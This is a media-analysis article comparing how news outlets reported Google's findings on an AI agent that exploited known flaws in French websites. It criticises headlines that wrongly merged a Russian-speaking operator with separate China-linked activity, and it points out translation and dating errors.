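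Lack of space is a better explanation for some headlines, since "Russian" is much shorter than "Russian-speaking". But it can't be the whole explanation, because HotNews's headline is slightly longer than Income Magazine's more accurate one. "Russia" probably also attracts more readers than a remark about the language of a configuration file. At many outlets an editor writes the headline, which could be why the articles at PRO TV and Geekweek are more careful than their headlines.

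### Two findings under one headline

Geekweek is the only outlet in the table that ran the Russian and Chinese findings together, and it did so in the parts of the page that many people see first. A web article can have several titles: one at the top of the page, another for browser tabs and search results, and others that appear when somebody shares it. Geekweek's were all different in what they claimed:

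- At the top of the page, the AI agent "struck from Russia".
- In the browser tab and in previews on X, "Google points to Russia and China".
- In previews on sites such as Facebook, a "Russian agent" hit France.

The short description that accompanies these titles goes further. It says that cybercriminals have handed control to AI agents that immediately turn patches into exploits, and that, according to Google, "the traces lead to Russia and China". Turning patches into exploits is what exploit_agent did. Someone who saw only this description would reasonably think that investigators had traced one attack to both countries.

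The text of the article doesn't make this mistake. It attributes the attack on the French websites to a suspected Russian-speaking operator, and mentions China-linked spies in a separate sentence about groups that are moving from typing instructions themselves to using platforms with several agents. The author evidently understood that the findings were separate. "Google points to Russia and China" is defensible as a summary of a long report that covers many hackers, but it is misleading next to a description of one particular attack.

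The error is more serious than writing "Russian" for "Russian-speaking", because it implies a made-up connection. A reader might think that Russia and China had worked together, which would be a major political story, or that Google couldn't decide between them. Google's report, as Otto describes it, supports neither idea, because the China-linked group was still building its framework.

This error is unlikely to have come from Politico, since none of the outlets that cite its story mentions China. A writer who had read only Politico's version would have had nothing to merge. Writers who summarised Google's whole report were more likely to make the error, because the report covers several groups and tools.

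Matthews dealt with this problem better than most. He covered each tool in its own paragraph, linking CAIRN to intrusions against organisations that included some in the US aerospace sector, and a tool based on PentAGI to scans of organisations across Asia. But he left out the Russian comments, so although his readers won't have blamed the wrong country, they missed the only clue to the attacker that Google had reported.

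### Smaller errors

Google's report came out on Monday, 16 November, but 15min dates the announcement to Sunday. The mistake does not affect the attribution.

Kommersant made a slightly more important translation error. It rendered the API keys for "auto-exploitation" as keys for "autonomous use". The mistake is understandable, because "exploitation" can simply mean using something, but it removes the word that ties the Russian text to the attack, since keys for "autonomous use" could belong to any harmless program.

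Stevenson warns of AI agents that can find and exploit zero-days. But the Google passage he quotes is about "n-day" flaws, which are already public, and exploit_agent's attacks used flaws of this kind. His readers could easily picture a more skilled attacker than the evidence suggests.

He also mentions a series of technical outages in the United States, both below his headline and in the text, and writes that "some" people blamed AI for them. The Jerusalem Post also mentions outages at the end of its story, reporting that Gil Messing, chief of staff at the security company Check Point, had suggested earlier in the week that malicious actors might have caused some of the recent failures in American aviation, communications and technology services. Messing predicted that evidence of this would emerge, which means he had none to show yet. Neither story gives any reason to connect the outages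 with exploit_agent, whose known targets were French websites, but mentioning them together invites readers to suspect Russian-speaking hackers of causing the outages.

### Reactions from experts and governments

These stories contain very little independent discussion of who was responsible. Information Age sought comment from Craig Costello, a computer scientist outside Google, but he discussed the technology and its effects and didn't assess the Russian link. His closest comment on who attacks whom was a general remark that well-resourced government hackers still had an "edge" in sophisticated, long-running operations against chosen targets.

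Matthews quotes GTIG's John Hultquist, who said attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues" with greater speed and scale. Hultquist works for the team that made the attribution, so he couldn't independently check it, and the quotation isn't about the attacker's identity.

The FBI warning in Stevenson's story was an earlier notice about ARTEX, a different tool. Stevenson writes that the FBI "has also come out" with a warning as Google published its own, which can make the FBI look like a second source for Google's claim. The FBI blamed "a variety of malicious cyber actors", and the passages Stevenson quotes name no country, so the notice adds no evidence that the operator was Russian-speaking.

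Otto, Matthews, Stevenson, Kommersant, NEWSru.co.il, Texty, PRO TV and The Jerusalem Post don't mention any response to the attribution from the Russian, Chinese or French government. The governments may still have responded, since most of these stories appeared within about a day of Google's report and the reporters don't mention asking officials for comment.

Google hadn't accused the Russian state of anything, so readers wouldn't have learned much from a Russian denial. They could learn far more from a French statement, because French investigators can approach the organisations on the operator's list and examine their records. Those records could show which attacks worked, what the intruder took and which addresses the connections came from.
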